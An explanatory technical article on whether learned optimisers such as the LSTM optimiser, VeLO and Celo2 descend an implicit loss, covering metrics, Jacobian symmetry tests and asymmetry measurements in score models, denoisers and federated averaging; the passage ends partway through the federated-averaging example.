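# Do learned optimisers perform gradient descent on an implicit loss function?

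## What a learned optimiser is, and what the question asks

Machine-learning models have parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model performs its task well, and an optimiser is the rule that makes the adjustments. People design most optimisers by hand. The standard one, gradient descent, moves the parameters downhill on the loss, a function that measures how badly the model is doing. A learned optimiser's own settings come from training on many tasks. It is usually a small neural network that turns information about the loss into steps, and its construction does not guarantee that those steps go downhill on any function. The question is whether there is nevertheless some function, perhaps different from the loss that the user supplied, on which the learned optimiser performs gradient descent. The answer depends on how one measures distance between parameter settings, because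 that choice affects which direction counts as steepest descent.

### From gradient descent to a learned update rule

Write θ for the parameters, a list of N numbers, and L(θ) for the task loss, a single number that is low when the model does well. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of partial derivatives of L, one for each parameter: how fast L rises as that parameter increases while the others stay put. Gradient descent repeats the step

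θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇L(θₜ),

where α, the learning rate, is a small positive number.

Most optimisers in use also have a memory. Momentum methods keep a running average of past gradients and step along the average. Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimiser, keeps a running average of the squared gradients as well and uses it to rescale the step for each parameter. Call these stored numbers the optimiser state, s. An optimiser is then a map f from the gradient, the parameters and the state to an update u and a new state:

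(uₜ, sₜ₊₁) = f(∇L(θₜ), θₜ, sₜ), and θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + uₜ.

Adam uses a hand-written formula for f, while a learned optimiser uses an f with its own adjustable parameters, φ. Meta-training is the process of finding φ.

Researchers had trained simple parametric update rules since about 1990, but the modern line of work starts with *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016). Its f is an LSTM (a neural network with a memory) that has two layers of 20 units. For each parameter separately, the LSTM takes the gradient and a hidden state and outputs the update. All parameters share the same φ, but each has its own hidden state.

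Meta-training runs two loops. In the inner loop the optimiser trains a model on some task. In the outer loop a second, ordinary optimiser (Adam, in this case) changes φ so that the inner loop goes better. "Better" needs a score, and Andrychowicz and colleagues used

F(φ) = the average over tasks of Σₜ wₜL(θₜ),

a weighted sum of the task losses along the run. If only the end result matters, the natural choice is to put all the weight on the last step. They gave every step a weight of 1 instead, because a score that counts only the last step carries no information about the steps before it. They then differentiated F through stretches of 20 inner steps.

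The resulting optimisers beat tuned versions of Adam and other standard rules on random 10-dimensional quadratic functions and on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. An optimiser trained on a digit network with 20 hidden units also worked on one with 40, and on one with two hidden layers. It failed when the network used ReLU activations instead of sigmoid ones.

Current systems differ mostly in engineering. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a system in which f is a network with two hidden layers of eight units. For each parameter, the network takes as input the gradient, the parameter's value, running averages of the gradient over three time spans, a running average of the squared gradient, and summaries of the rows and columns of the weight matrix containing the parameter. A fixed procedure then orthogonalises and normalises the matrix of outputs.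 The user still sets the step size, and in the full system a variant of Adam updates the one-dimensional parameters, so meta-training supplies only the core of the rule.

Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 on four image-classification tasks with 8×8-pixel images, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Differentiating through runs that long gives very noisy estimates of the slope of F, so they added random perturbations to φ, ran the perturbed optimisers, and estimated the slope by averaging the perturbations, weighted by the score each obtained. They updated φ after every 50 inner steps and continued from the partly trained model instead of restarting. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours. The rule then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in its meta-training, and outperformed a well-tuned Adam variant. VeLO, an earlier learned optimiser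 whose meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, did not generalise to that scale. All these comparisons measure how fast the task loss falls, and do not show what function, if any, the rule itself descends.

### Task loss, meta-objective and implicit loss

The question involves three functions that are easy to confuse. The task loss L is a function of θ that the user supplies. The score F is the meta-objective, a function of φ that is used only during meta-training. The implicit loss L̃ is also a function of θ, but nobody supplies it. It is whatever function the optimiser's updates descend, if there is one.

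The meta-objective often contains the task loss, which is one source of the confusion, but the two can differ a good deal. VeLO's designers scored it on the final loss of each run, while Celo2's score is the average over the run. Moudgil and colleagues connect this choice to a visible difference in behaviour: the norms they tracked during training follow an odd course under VeLO, and under Celo2 they look much as they do under the Adam variant. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, point out that the score can also be the loss on validation data, which the inner loop never uses. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, go further. At the start of their meta-training the task loss has no weight at all, and the rule scores well to the extent that its steps match those of a hand-designed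 expert optimiser in direction and size. The weight then shifts gradually from imitation to the task loss. (Starting from Celo2, the method gave the lowest validation loss on language models of 30 and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion the hand-designed optimiser Muon was still ahead.)

Weight decay gives the simplest case of an implicit loss that differs from the task loss. This common addition to gradient descent shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so that the update, leaving out the learning rate, is u = −∇L − λθ for some small λ. That is exactly the negative gradient of

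L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

With a single parameter, L = (θ − 1)² and λ = 0.5, the task loss is lowest at θ = 1, but the rule converges to θ = 0.8. Someone who saw only the task loss would predict the wrong endpoint. Here a designer added the extra term deliberately and can write it down. A meta-trained network might have acquired a similar pull, or a stranger one, that nobody has a formula for.

### Why a gradient needs a metric

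Gradient descent, also called steepest descent, takes the step that lowers the loss most among all steps of a given small length. Which step that is depends on how length is measured. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) raises this point against neuroscientists who propose that synapses follow a gradient, and illustrates it with a mountaineer reading a map. On an accurate map, the steepest route crosses the contour lines at right angles. If the map has been sheared sideways and the mountaineer again draws a route at right angles to the contours, it will be a different route on the ground.

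A small calculation also shows that the direction of gradient descent depends on the coordinates. The loss L = ½(x² + y²) has its minimum at the origin. At x = 1, y = 1, both partial derivatives are 1, so gradient descent decreases x and y equally and moves straight toward the minimum. If we replace x with a = x + y and keep y, the loss becomes ½((a − y)² + y²). At the same starting point, its derivative with respect to a is 1 and its derivative with respect to y is 0, so gradient descent decreases a and leaves y unchanged. In the original coordinates, this step decreases only x, so it no longer points straight at the minimum.

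Shearing is not essential, nor is a second dimension. Surace and colleagues take the cost C(x) = (x − 1)², with x positive, and start from x = 2. Following the derivative in x at rate η gives

x(t) = 1 + e^(−2ηt).

But one could just as well describe the same quantity by its square root, y = √x. The cost is then (y² − 1)², and following its derivative in y, then translating back, gives

x(t) = 1 / (1 − ½e^(−8ηt)).

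Both trajectories start at 2 and approach 1, but at different speeds. When ηt = 0.25, x is about 1.61 on one and about 1.07 on the other. With a single parameter, the two runs still pass through the same values at different times, but with two or more parameters they follow different paths, as on the sheared map.

The remedy is to state the ruler. A metric is a symmetric matrix M that assigns to a small step v the squared length vᵀMv. It must be positive definite, meaning that every step other than zero has a positive length, and it may vary from one θ to another. The direction of steepest descent on L is then −M⁻¹∇L. If M is the identity matrix I, lengths are the familiar Euclidean ones and the formula reduces to plain gradient descent. The run in √x is gradient descent in x under the metric 1/(4x), and the route on the sheared map is gradient descent under the metric whose rows are (1,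 1) and (1, 2). Whatever the metric, a small enough step still lowers the loss, because along the path

dL/dt = −∇LᵀM⁻¹∇L,

which is negative wherever the gradient is not zero.

A loss therefore determines a direction only together with a metric, and many metrics are possible. Surace and colleagues count ½N(N + 1) functions to specify for N parameters, which is 500,500 for a thousand parameters. The difficulty is clear when parameters have different physical units, since there is no arithmetical rule for how many millivolts equal one second. The parameters of a neural network have no units, but the ordinary metric still depends on the coordinates the programmer happened to choose.

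Many authors use "natural gradient descent" only for updates of the form −M⁻¹∇L in which the metric M is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a step changes a probability distribution. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) uses the term for any metric M. This broader sense is the relevant one for learned optimisers, because there is no reason to assume a particular metric in advance.

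### Three readings of the question

Fix a task, and suppose for the moment that the optimiser has no memory. The gradient of L depends only on θ, so the update depends only on θ as well, and the rule is a vector field: an arrow u(θ) at every parameter setting. (If the gradients come from random samples of data, take the average arrow.) For small steps one can treat the run as continuous motion, dθ/dt = u(θ). The claim under test is that

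u = −M⁻¹∇L̃

for some implicit loss L̃. How much this says depends on what one may choose.

On the strictest reading, the metric is the ordinary one, M = I, and only L̃ is unspecified. The update u must then be a conservative field, meaning the gradient of some function. The Jacobian J of the update has entries ∂uᵢ/∂θⱼ, which measure how each component of the update changes with each parameter. J is symmetric for any conservative field, so a symmetry test on J can refute the claim. For plain gradient descent on the task loss L, J = −H, where H is the Hessian of L, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. Any other metric could replace I, as long as one names it before looking at the updates.

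On a looser reading, the question is whether some pair of a loss L̃ and a metric M reproduces the arrows, where M can vary across parameter space. Rules that fail the strict reading can pass this one. Shoji and colleagues consider the linear system dθ/dt = Aθ, where A is not symmetric but θ still converges to zero. No function has Aθ as its ordinary gradient, but they construct a metric in which the motion is steepest descent on a quadratic function.

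A Lyapunov function makes the construction possible. This is a function V of the parameters that never increases along the motion, so that dV/dt ≤ 0. It is strict if it decreases everywhere except at fixed points, where the update is zero. A strict Lyapunov function is nearly all that the looser reading requires. *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, 2012) states the theorem in its title. The looser reading is therefore much easier to satisfy, and a "yes" to it is less informative.

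Neither reading quite fits the optimisers people build, because they have memory. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, call a learned optimiser Markovian if it uses only the current parameters and gradient, and non-Markovian if it also uses earlier ones. The LSTM of Andrychowicz and colleagues and the running averages in Celo2 both retain information from earlier steps. An optimiser with momentum can make different updates at the same θ depending on whether it is moving down a slope or back up, so no function of θ alone can account for both updates, whatever the metric.

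Under the remaining reading, the question is therefore whether the combined vector of parameters and state, z = (θ, s), performs gradient descent on some L̃(θ, s) in some metric. Shoji and colleagues note that enlarging the space this way brings momentum-like rules back into their framework. The drawback is that the implicit loss then ranks combinations of parameters and state, and the metric has to set the size of a change in a running average relative to a change in a weight.

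The answer matters because an implicit loss would tell where a rule tends. *Adaptive Susceptibility and Heterogeneity in Contagion Models on Networks* (2019) lists the relevant facts among the standard properties of gradient systems: the function that the system descends is a Lyapunov function for it, and the points where that function's gradient vanishes are exactly the system's resting points. An example from *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* shows how much one can read off. The motion

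dx₁/dt = −2x₁(x₁ − 1)(2x₁ − 1), dx₂/dt = −2x₂

is gradient descent on V = x₁²(x₁ − 1)² + x₂². This function has two valleys, at (0, 0) and (1, 0), with a pass between them at (½, 0). Without simulating anything, one knows that every run starting with x₁ below ½ ends in the valley at (0, 0) and every run starting above ½ ends in the valley at (1, 0). Changing the metric alters the route and the speed, and can move the line that divides the two groups of starting points, but it leaves the resting points where they are, since M⁻¹∇V is zero only where ∇V is.

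This knowledge is scarce for learned optimisers. Harrison and colleagues report that they often diverge when a run is longer than those in meta-training, or when the task is unlike the meta-training tasks. Celo2 stayed stable for 50,000 steps on an image task, 25 times the length of its longest meta-training run, but Moudgil and colleagues learned this by running it. With an implicit loss, one could in principle predict such stability without running the optimiser. Doing so for new tasks requires a rule for deriving the implicit loss L̃ from each task loss, not just L̃ for one task. For weight decay, the rule is "add (λ/2)‖θ‖²".

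## The test when the metric is fixed: is the Jacobian symmetric?

Weight decay has a formula, so its implicit loss is easy to write down. When the optimiser is a trained network, we can only compute its update u(θ) at any given θ. Once the metric is fixed, these updates are enough to determine whether an implicit loss exists on a given task, even if nobody can guess what it is. The Euclidean metric is the simplest case.

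### Where the condition comes from

Suppose that u = −∇L̃. Component i of the update is then −∂L̃/∂θᵢ, and differentiating it with respect to θⱼ gives

Jᵢⱼ = ∂uᵢ/∂θⱼ = −∂²L̃/∂θⱼ∂θᵢ.

If L̃ is smooth, its second derivatives don't depend on the order of differentiation, so Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ. If a small increase in parameter 5 changes the update to parameter 2 by some amount, the same increase in parameter 2 must change the update to parameter 5 by the same amount. With a single parameter the condition always holds, and every continuous update rule is gradient descent on some loss. With N parameters there are ½N(N − 1) equalities to check at every point, or 499,500 for a thousand parameters. A violation of any of them at any θ rules out a smooth implicit loss.

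The converse is the Poincaré lemma. In the form that *On The Hidden Biases of Flow Matching Samplers* (2025) uses, a continuously differentiable vector field on the whole of N-dimensional space is a gradient field if and only if its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere. The proof builds the function. Pick a starting point θ₀, write d = θ − θ₀, and add up the arrows along the straight line from θ₀ to θ:

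L̃(θ) = −∫₀¹ u(θ₀ + td)·d dt.

We can check this by differentiating the integrand (without the minus sign) with respect to θᵢ, which gives uᵢ + t Σⱼ dⱼ ∂uⱼ/∂θᵢ, evaluated at θ₀ + td. Because the Jacobian is symmetric, we can replace ∂uⱼ/∂θᵢ with ∂uᵢ/∂θⱼ, and the expression becomes the derivative of t·uᵢ(θ₀ + td) with respect to t. Integrating from t = 0 to 1 gives uᵢ(θ), so −∂L̃/∂θᵢ = uᵢ.

The lemma also holds on smaller regions, provided they have no holes. It fails, for example, for the field (−y, x)/(x² + y²) on the plane without the origin. The Jacobian is symmetric there, but the arrows all point counterclockwise around the origin. If the field were the negative gradient of a function, that function would decrease all the way around a circle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

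An equivalent condition covers this case too. A continuous field is a gradient field exactly when its arrows cancel around every closed path:

∮ u·dθ = 0.

This version needs no derivatives of u. In physics, it means that a force does no net work around a loop. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, propose it as a check on neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. Chemists use these networks to find stable arrangements of atoms by following the forces downhill. Bigi and colleagues point out that if the loop integral is not zero, the search can keep moving indefinitely, and methods that compare energies before and after a step lack the energy values they need.

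The loop integral around a small parallelogram with sides εa and εb is approximately ε²(bᵀJa − aᵀJb). This is zero for every a and b only if J is symmetric, so the loop condition implies the symmetry condition.

### A rule that treats each gradient component separately

Consider a rule without memory that applies the same function φ to each component of the gradient:

uᵢ = −φ(∂ᵢL), where ∂ᵢL is short for ∂L/∂θᵢ.

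This is the design of Andrychowicz and colleagues' LSTM with the memory removed. By the chain rule,

Jᵢⱼ = −φ′(∂ᵢL)Hᵢⱼ.

H is symmetric, but the factor in front of it depends on the row. Suppose L = ½θᵀHθ with H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and let φ be tanh, which leaves small gradients almost unchanged and limits large ones to a size below 1. This is a smooth version of clipping, which researchers have also found in trained optimisers. At θ = (1, 0) the gradient is (2, 1). The slope of tanh is 0.071 at 2 and 0.420 at 1, so the off-diagonal entries of J are −0.071 and −0.420. Because these entries differ, J is not symmetric and no Euclidean implicit loss exists.

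Trying to construct L̃ also shows the failure. If we add up the arrows from (0, 0) to (2, −1), L̃ comes out 0.99 higher at (2, −1) than at (0, 0) by way of (2, 0), but 1.60 higher by way of (0, −1). No function can have both values at the same point.

This rule passes the test only if φ has the same slope at ∂ᵢL and ∂ⱼL for every pair of parameters with Hᵢⱼ ≠ 0. This condition holds when the loss is a sum of separate functions of each parameter, because H is then diagonal. It also holds when φ is linear, which makes the rule plain gradient descent. A learned optimiser can therefore pass on one task and fail on another, and a nonlinear φ will fail on most tasks where the parameters interact.

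It is easy to read too much into such a failure. The tanh rule reduces L at every step, if the steps are small. A rule can even move in exactly the direction of steepest descent and still fail. Let u = −s(θ)∇L, where s is a learning rate that varies from place to place. Then

J = −(sH + ∇L∇sᵀ),

which is symmetric only where ∇s is parallel to ∇L, that is, where the learning rate changes only in the direction in which the loss changes. Normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length, does not meet this condition. At θ = (1, 0) in the example above, its off-diagonal entries are 0.268 and 0. So a rule that fails the Euclidean test may be doing nothing more unusual than going straight downhill on the task loss at an uneven pace.

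A related problem arises when a rule blends several gradient fields in proportions that depend on θ. *On The Hidden Biases of Flow Matching Samplers* treats a velocity field of this kind, used for generating data, in which every ingredient vᵢ has a symmetric Jacobian and a weight wᵢ. All of the asymmetry comes from the variation of the weights:

J − Jᵀ = Σᵢ (vᵢ∇wᵢᵀ − ∇wᵢvᵢᵀ).

If a learned optimiser shifts gradually from one strategy to another as it moves through parameter space, its Jacobian would become asymmetric in the same way, even if each strategy were gradient descent on some loss.

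*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) applies the symmetry test to evolution strategies, optimisers that estimate a slope by trying random changes to the weights. To save computation, the version in question builds each random change to a weight matrix from low-rank factors. Let W be a 2×2 weight matrix and let the function be f(W) = cos(w₁₁ + 2w₂₂). The true gradient always points along diag(1, 2), in one direction or the other. The average update always points along

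diag(1/(1 + σ²/r), 2/(1 + 4σ²/r)),

where σ is the size of the random changes and r is their rank. With σ = r = 1 this is diag(0.5, 0.4), so the rule moves w₂₂ less than w₁₁ although f is twice as sensitive to it. The Jacobian is the outer product of these two directions, up to a scalar, and an outer product is symmetric only if its two vectors are parallel. They are not parallel for any finite r. The field is therefore not conservative, although its purpose is to estimate a gradient.

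### Testing in another known metric

For a metric M other than the identity, the claim u = −M⁻¹∇L̃ is equivalent to Mu = −∇L̃, so we can test it by checking whether the Jacobian of Mu is symmetric. If M varies with θ, this means differentiating the product Mu, not just multiplying J by M. The same update may fail the test under a different metric. Surace and colleagues give this test in the language of differential geometry and add that if a rule has a single stable resting point, the set of starting points that lead to it has no holes. If the test succeeds on that set, integrating Mu from the resting point along any path gives −L̃, and L̃ is unique up to an added constant.

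Tang, Yuan and Ma (2012), in *Determine dynamical behaviors by the Lyapunov function in competitive Lotka-Volterra systems*, work through a small example:

dx₁/dt = 3x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂.

The off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are 3 and 1, so the system fails the symmetry test in the Euclidean metric. In the metric diag(⅓, 1), the field to test is (x₂, x₁ − 2x₂). The off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are both 1, so it passes, and the implicit loss is x₂² − x₁x₂. This loss has a saddle point at the origin and no minimum, and almost every run diverges to infinity. Passing the test shows that a rule descends some function, but that function may have no minimum.

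Their main subject is a family of models of competing species. In the simplest of these, with two species whose populations are x₁ and x₂, the ruler has to vary from place to place:

dx₁/dt = x₁(b₁ − x₁ − αx₂), dx₂/dt = x₂(b₂ − βx₁ − x₂).

The Jacobian's off-diagonal entries, −αx₁ and −βx₂, generally differ. In the metric diag(β/x₁, α/x₂), which gives more weight to a given change in a population when that population is small, both become −αβ. The implicit loss is a quadratic function of the two populations, and its shape shows whether the species coexist or one dies out.

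The tanh rule also passes the test in a suitable metric. Where the task loss is convex, its own Hessian can serve as the ruler, and steepest descent on L in that metric is Newton's method. For the quadratic loss above,

Hu = −Hφ(∇L) = −∇ Σᵢ Φ(∂ᵢL),

where Φ is a function whose derivative is φ. The right-hand side is a gradient, so the test succeeds, and at θ = (1, 0) the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian of Hu are both −0.981. For tanh, Φ is ln cosh, and the implicit loss is ln cosh(2θ₁ + θ₂) + ln cosh(θ₁ + 2θ₂), which differs from L but has the same minimum.

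A type of image denoiser analysed by Reehorst and Schniter (2018) in *Regularization by Denoising* helps explain this success. The denoiser multiplies the image by a matrix W, shrinks each resulting component separately, and multiplies by Wᵀ. Its Jacobian is WᵀDW with D diagonal, which is always symmetric. The tanh rule has only the first two steps, in which H turns θ into the gradient and φ acts on each component. Its Jacobian is therefore −DH, which lacks a factor on the left. Multiplying by the Hessian metric adds that factor and gives −HDH, which is symmetric.

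The test's result therefore depends on the metric, and it is informative only if the metric was chosen for some reason other than the updates. For biological systems, Surace and colleagues suggest three such reasons. The metric could reflect the energy a cell spends on changing each parameter. It could treat equal percentage changes as equally large, which makes it constant on a logarithmic scale. Or it could treat all neurons of the same type alike. The last suggestion applies most directly to artificial networks, because the hidden units within a layer are usually interchangeable.

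A metric tailored to the rule is a different matter. For any φ that preserves the sign of its input, define

M = diag(∂ᵢL/φ(∂ᵢL)).

Then M⁻¹∇L has components φ(∂ᵢL), so u = −M⁻¹∇L and the rule is gradient descent on the task loss itself. At θ = (1, 0) the metric for tanh is diag(2.07, 1.31), and it approaches the identity where the gradient is small. The algebra is correct, but the metric already encodes how much the rule stretches or shrinks each component at each θ. Positive entries mean only that every parameter moves against its own partial derivative. The metric can also break down at isolated gradient values. With φ(g) = g³ its entries are 1/(∂ᵢL)², which is infinite wherever ∂ᵢL = 0.

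A convex dissipation potential gives a more demanding description. This is a function ψ(v) for the cost of moving at velocity v, and the rule chooses the v that minimises

∇L·v + ψ(v).

With ψ(v) = ½vᵀMv, the minimiser is −M⁻¹∇L, so a metric is the special case of a quadratic cost. The tanh rule corresponds to

ψ(v) = Σᵢ [vᵢ artanh vᵢ + ½ ln(1 − vᵢ²)],

which grows ever more steeply as the speed of any parameter approaches 1 and rules out higher speeds. The same ψ applies at every θ and on every task, whereas the tailored metric has to change with both. The price is a stronger condition on φ, which must be increasing as well as sign-preserving. Suppose a trained rule discounts extreme gradients, as φ(g) = g/(1 + g²) does. A gradient of ½ and a gradient of 2 then both produce an update of size 0.4, and no convex cost that is smooth in v can lead to the same velocity from two different slopes.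 The metric diag(1 + (∂ᵢL)²) still reproduces this rule perfectly well. The cubic rule is the opposite case: its cost, ¾ Σᵢ |vᵢ|^(4/3), is convex and finite everywhere, while its tailored metric is not.

### Measuring asymmetry in a large model

For a network with a million parameters, J has 10¹² entries, too many to compute. Random vectors make it possible to estimate the size of J − Jᵀ without doing so. Draw two vectors a and b with independent standard Gaussian entries and compute

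q = aᵀJb − bᵀJa = aᵀ(J − Jᵀ)b.

The average of q² over many draws estimates the squared Frobenius norm ‖J − Jᵀ‖², which is the sum of the squared entries of J − Jᵀ. The cross terms average to zero because the random entries are independent with mean zero. Up to sign and a factor of ε², q is also the loop integral around a tiny parallelogram with sides along a and b, so the estimator in effect checks random small loops.

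Each draw requires only the products Ja and Jb. Automatic differentiation can compute them, or one can perturb the parameters and take a difference:

Jb ≈ [u(θ + εb) − u(θ − εb)]/(2ε).

If the arithmetic is exact and J is not symmetric, q is almost certainly nonzero, so one draw is enough to refute a Euclidean implicit loss. Estimating the size of the asymmetry takes more draws. When the asymmetry is spread over many directions, the standard deviation of q² is about 1.4 times its mean, so an error of 10 per cent requires about 200 draws. When it is confined to a single plane, the same error requires about 500.

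If we can also multiply by Jᵀ, a less noisy alternative is to average ‖Jv − Jᵀv‖², using one random vector v per sample. *Simulation-Free Differential Dynamics through Neural Conservation Laws* (Hua and Vanden-Eijnden, 2025) notes that each vector requires one Jacobian-vector product and one vector-Jacobian product. For a learned optimiser, the vector-Jacobian product requires backpropagating through the optimiser and the gradient it receives, so the two-vector version can be more convenient.

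The result needs a scale. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, use

A = ‖J − Jᵀ‖² / (4‖J‖²),

averaged over the points at which they measure it. A is 0 for a symmetric matrix and 1 for an antisymmetric one (Jᵀ = −J), and a large matrix of independent random entries scores about ½. The average of ‖Jb‖² over the same random vectors supplies the denominator. The tanh rule at θ = (1, 0) has A = 0.067. Other authors use √A, or leave out the 4 so that the scale runs to 4, and this makes published figures look less comparable than they are.

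A low score can also be an artefact of what one measures. If we compute the score for the new parameters θ + αu instead of the update u, the Jacobian becomes I + αJ, and the identity matrix dominates the score's denominator. With α = 0.1, the tanh rule's score drops from 0.067 to 0.0003, although the rule is the same. Strong weight decay has a similar effect, because it adds a multiple of the identity to J and leaves J − Jᵀ unchanged.

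### Noise, finite steps and kinks

Optimisers usually receive gradients computed on small random samples of data (minibatches). If each evaluation of u uses a fresh minibatch, the difference quotient divides the noise by ε, and the estimate of ‖J − Jᵀ‖² is too large by s²/ε², where s² is the total variance of the update. Plain stochastic gradient descent would then appear badly asymmetric, and a smaller ε would increase the error. Using one minibatch for all the evaluations in a draw removes this error. To estimate the asymmetry of the average update, one can compute q on two independent minibatches, with the same a and b, and average the product of the two values instead of q².

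Noise also changes the field, since the average of φ over noisy gradients is not φ of the average gradient. For example, suppose a rule uses only the sign of each gradient component. If the gradient has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ much larger than the gradient, the average of the signs is nearly proportional to ∂ᵢL/σ. If σ is the same for every parameter, the average field is nearly plain gradient descent and nearly passes the Euclidean test. If σ varies between parameters, each parameter effectively has its own learning rate, and the field fails unless one adjusts the metric. The test result for a given optimiser can therefore depend on the batch size.

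The test applies to the field u, which gives the update at each point in parameter space. The total displacement over several updates is a different field, and its Jacobian can be asymmetric even when the Jacobian of each update is symmetric. This can happen in federated averaging, where devices take several gradient steps before a server averages the results. Reconstructing u from checkpoints saved several updates apart means testing the total displacement.

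Kinks are more dangerous because they can make a rule pass when it should fail. Reehorst and Schniter exclude the boundaries where a denoiser's behaviour changes abruptly, since these boundaries occupy no volume. This is harmless when the test finds asymmetry, because asymmetry on either side of a boundary is enough to refute an implicit loss, but it can make a positive result misleading. The Jacobian of the sign rule u = −sign(∇L) is zero, and therefore symmetric, wherever it exists. Yet on the quadratic loss above, integrating the rule's updates from (0, 0) to (2, −1) makes L̃ rise by 1 through (2, 0) and by 2 through (0, −1). All of the discrepancy comes from crossing the lines where a gradient component changes sign, and random tangent vectors at typical points will never detect it. For rules with clipping, thresholds or ReLU units, loop integrals over paths long enough to cross the boundaries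 are a safer check.

### Asymmetry in trained networks

Researchers have made this measurement on neural networks whose output is supposed to be a gradient. Score models, which generate images, estimate the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density, but the usual architecture can output any vector field. Chao and colleagues measured A for one such model, NCSN++, on four sets of small images. Reehorst and Schniter studied denoisers because a popular method for restoring images was presented as minimising an explicit function whose gradient is x − f(x), where f is the denoiser. They proved that no such function exists if the Jacobian of f is not symmetric, then computed the full Jacobian of six denoisers on 17 image patches of 16×16 pixels. The table gives both sets of results, with the denoiser figures divided by 4 to put them on the same scale.

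| Field | A (0 = symmetric, 1 = antisymmetric) |
|---|---|
| Score model, SVHN | 0.0007 |
| Score model, ImageNet at 32×32 | 0.0007 |
| Score model, CIFAR-10 | 0.0019 |
| Score model, CIFAR-100 | 0.0023 |
| Denoiser: shrinkage between W and Wᵀ | about 10⁻²¹ |
| Denoiser: DnCNN (neural network) | 0.0043 |
| Denoiser: TNRD (trained) | 0.0095 |
| Denoiser: non-local means | 0.063 |
| Denoiser: BM3D | 0.305 |
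| Denoiser: median filter | 0.375 |

The trained fields are much closer to symmetric than the hand-designed median filter or BM3D, but none of them is exactly symmetric. At a score of 0.0019, the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian is still about 4 per cent as large as the whole. *Net2Net* (2025) compares denoisers by the same ratio, finds that a network called DRUNet has the lowest value, and concludes that its Jacobian is symmetric. That conclusion is too strong, because a field with a small score may still have no exact implicit loss.

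Controls help to interpret such numbers. In *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*, Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025) used the single-vector estimator on a denoiser for 256×256 colour images, whose Jacobian has 196,608 rows, with ten random vectors for each of 50 images per noise level. They also built a small artificial problem for which they could calculate the ideal denoiser exactly, and compared that denoiser's Jacobian, which is symmetric, with the Jacobian of a network trained on the same problem. The Jacobians of both trained networks were clearly asymmetric. For a learned optimiser, the natural control would be plain gradient descent on the same task, because any asymmetry measured for gradient descent must come from the measurement.

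The practical effect of a small asymmetry is less clear. When Chao and colleagues added a penalty on ‖J − Jᵀ‖² to training, A on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.0019 to 0.0008, and the sampler produced slightly better images with 124 network evaluations instead of 170. But an architecture that guaranteed a symmetric Jacobian needed 343 evaluations and produced much worse images, apparently because the constraint made the network less able to fit the data. Reehorst and Schniter found that the restoration method with the median filter settled at a resting point, but the function it was supposed to minimise did not decrease.

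One reason to expect higher asymmetry scores from learned optimisers than from these networks is that their training objectives differ. Score models and denoisers train toward a target that is a gradient field, or one for which the ideal network has a symmetric Jacobian, so better training tends to reduce the asymmetry. Meta-training instead rewards a low task loss, which a rule can achieve with the uneven step sizes and componentwise limits that make a Jacobian asymmetric.

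## Rules that have been put to the test: repeated gradient steps and reinforcement learning

A single step of gradient descent passes the symmetry test by construction, but two steps taken together usually fail it. This matters for learned optimisers because meta-training rewards a low loss after many steps, and a rule that learned to combine several gradient steps into one update would usually fail the test too.

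### Two steps of gradient descent

Start at θ, take a step of size η to θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), and take another from there. The total displacement is

u(θ) = −η[∇L(θ) + ∇L(θ′)].

The second gradient also depends on θ, through θ′, whose Jacobian is I − ηH(θ). By the chain rule,

J = −η[H(θ) + H(θ′)(I − ηH(θ))].

Every term here is symmetric except the product of the two Hessians, and transposing a product of symmetric matrices reverses its order. Hence

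J − Jᵀ = η²[H(θ′)H(θ) − H(θ)H(θ′)],

which is zero only if the two Hessians commute, meaning that the loss has a common set of principal axes at θ and θ′. Take L = x²y at the point (1, 1), with η = 0.1. The first step leads to (0.8, 0.9), and the off-diagonal entries of J are −0.324 and −0.328.

The difference is small because the two Hessians are nearly equal when the step is short. In general, J − Jᵀ shrinks like η³ and J like η, so halving the learning rate cuts the relative asymmetry to about a quarter. But the asymmetry can build up over many steps, because the Jacobian is then a product of many factors I − ηH, minus I.

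Looking at several steps at once can also hide an asymmetry. Suppose a rule rotates θ by 90 degrees about the origin at each step. No loss has this rotation as its Euclidean gradient step. But two steps move θ to −θ, and the displacement −2θ equals −∇‖θ‖². Someone who saved only every second checkpoint would therefore find that the updates exactly match gradient descent on ‖θ‖².

### Federated averaging and its surrogate loss

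Federated averaging lets many devices (clients) train one model without pooling their data. In each round, every client starts from the server's current θ and takes k gradient steps on its own loss, and the server then averages the results. Charles and Rush (2021), in *Iterated Vector Fields and Conservatism, with Applications to Federated Learning*, asked when the server's updates are gradient descent on some function. The server's displacement is the average of the clients' displacements, so its updates are gradient descent if each client's k-step displacement is a conservative field. They call the resulting function the surrogate loss, which is an implicit loss in the sense used here.

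A one-dimensional case shows how far it can lie from the stated loss. Let one client have the loss ½θ² and the other (3/2)(θ − 1)², and let each take ten steps with η = 0.1. The first client multiplies its distance from 0 by 0.9 at every step, so after ten steps it has covered 65 per cent of the way. The second multiplies its distance from 1 by 0.7 and covers 97 per cent. The server's displacement is therefore

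u(θ) = −½[0.651θ + 0.972(θ − 1)],

which is the negative gradient of

L̃(θ) = 0.163θ² + 0.243(θ − 1)².

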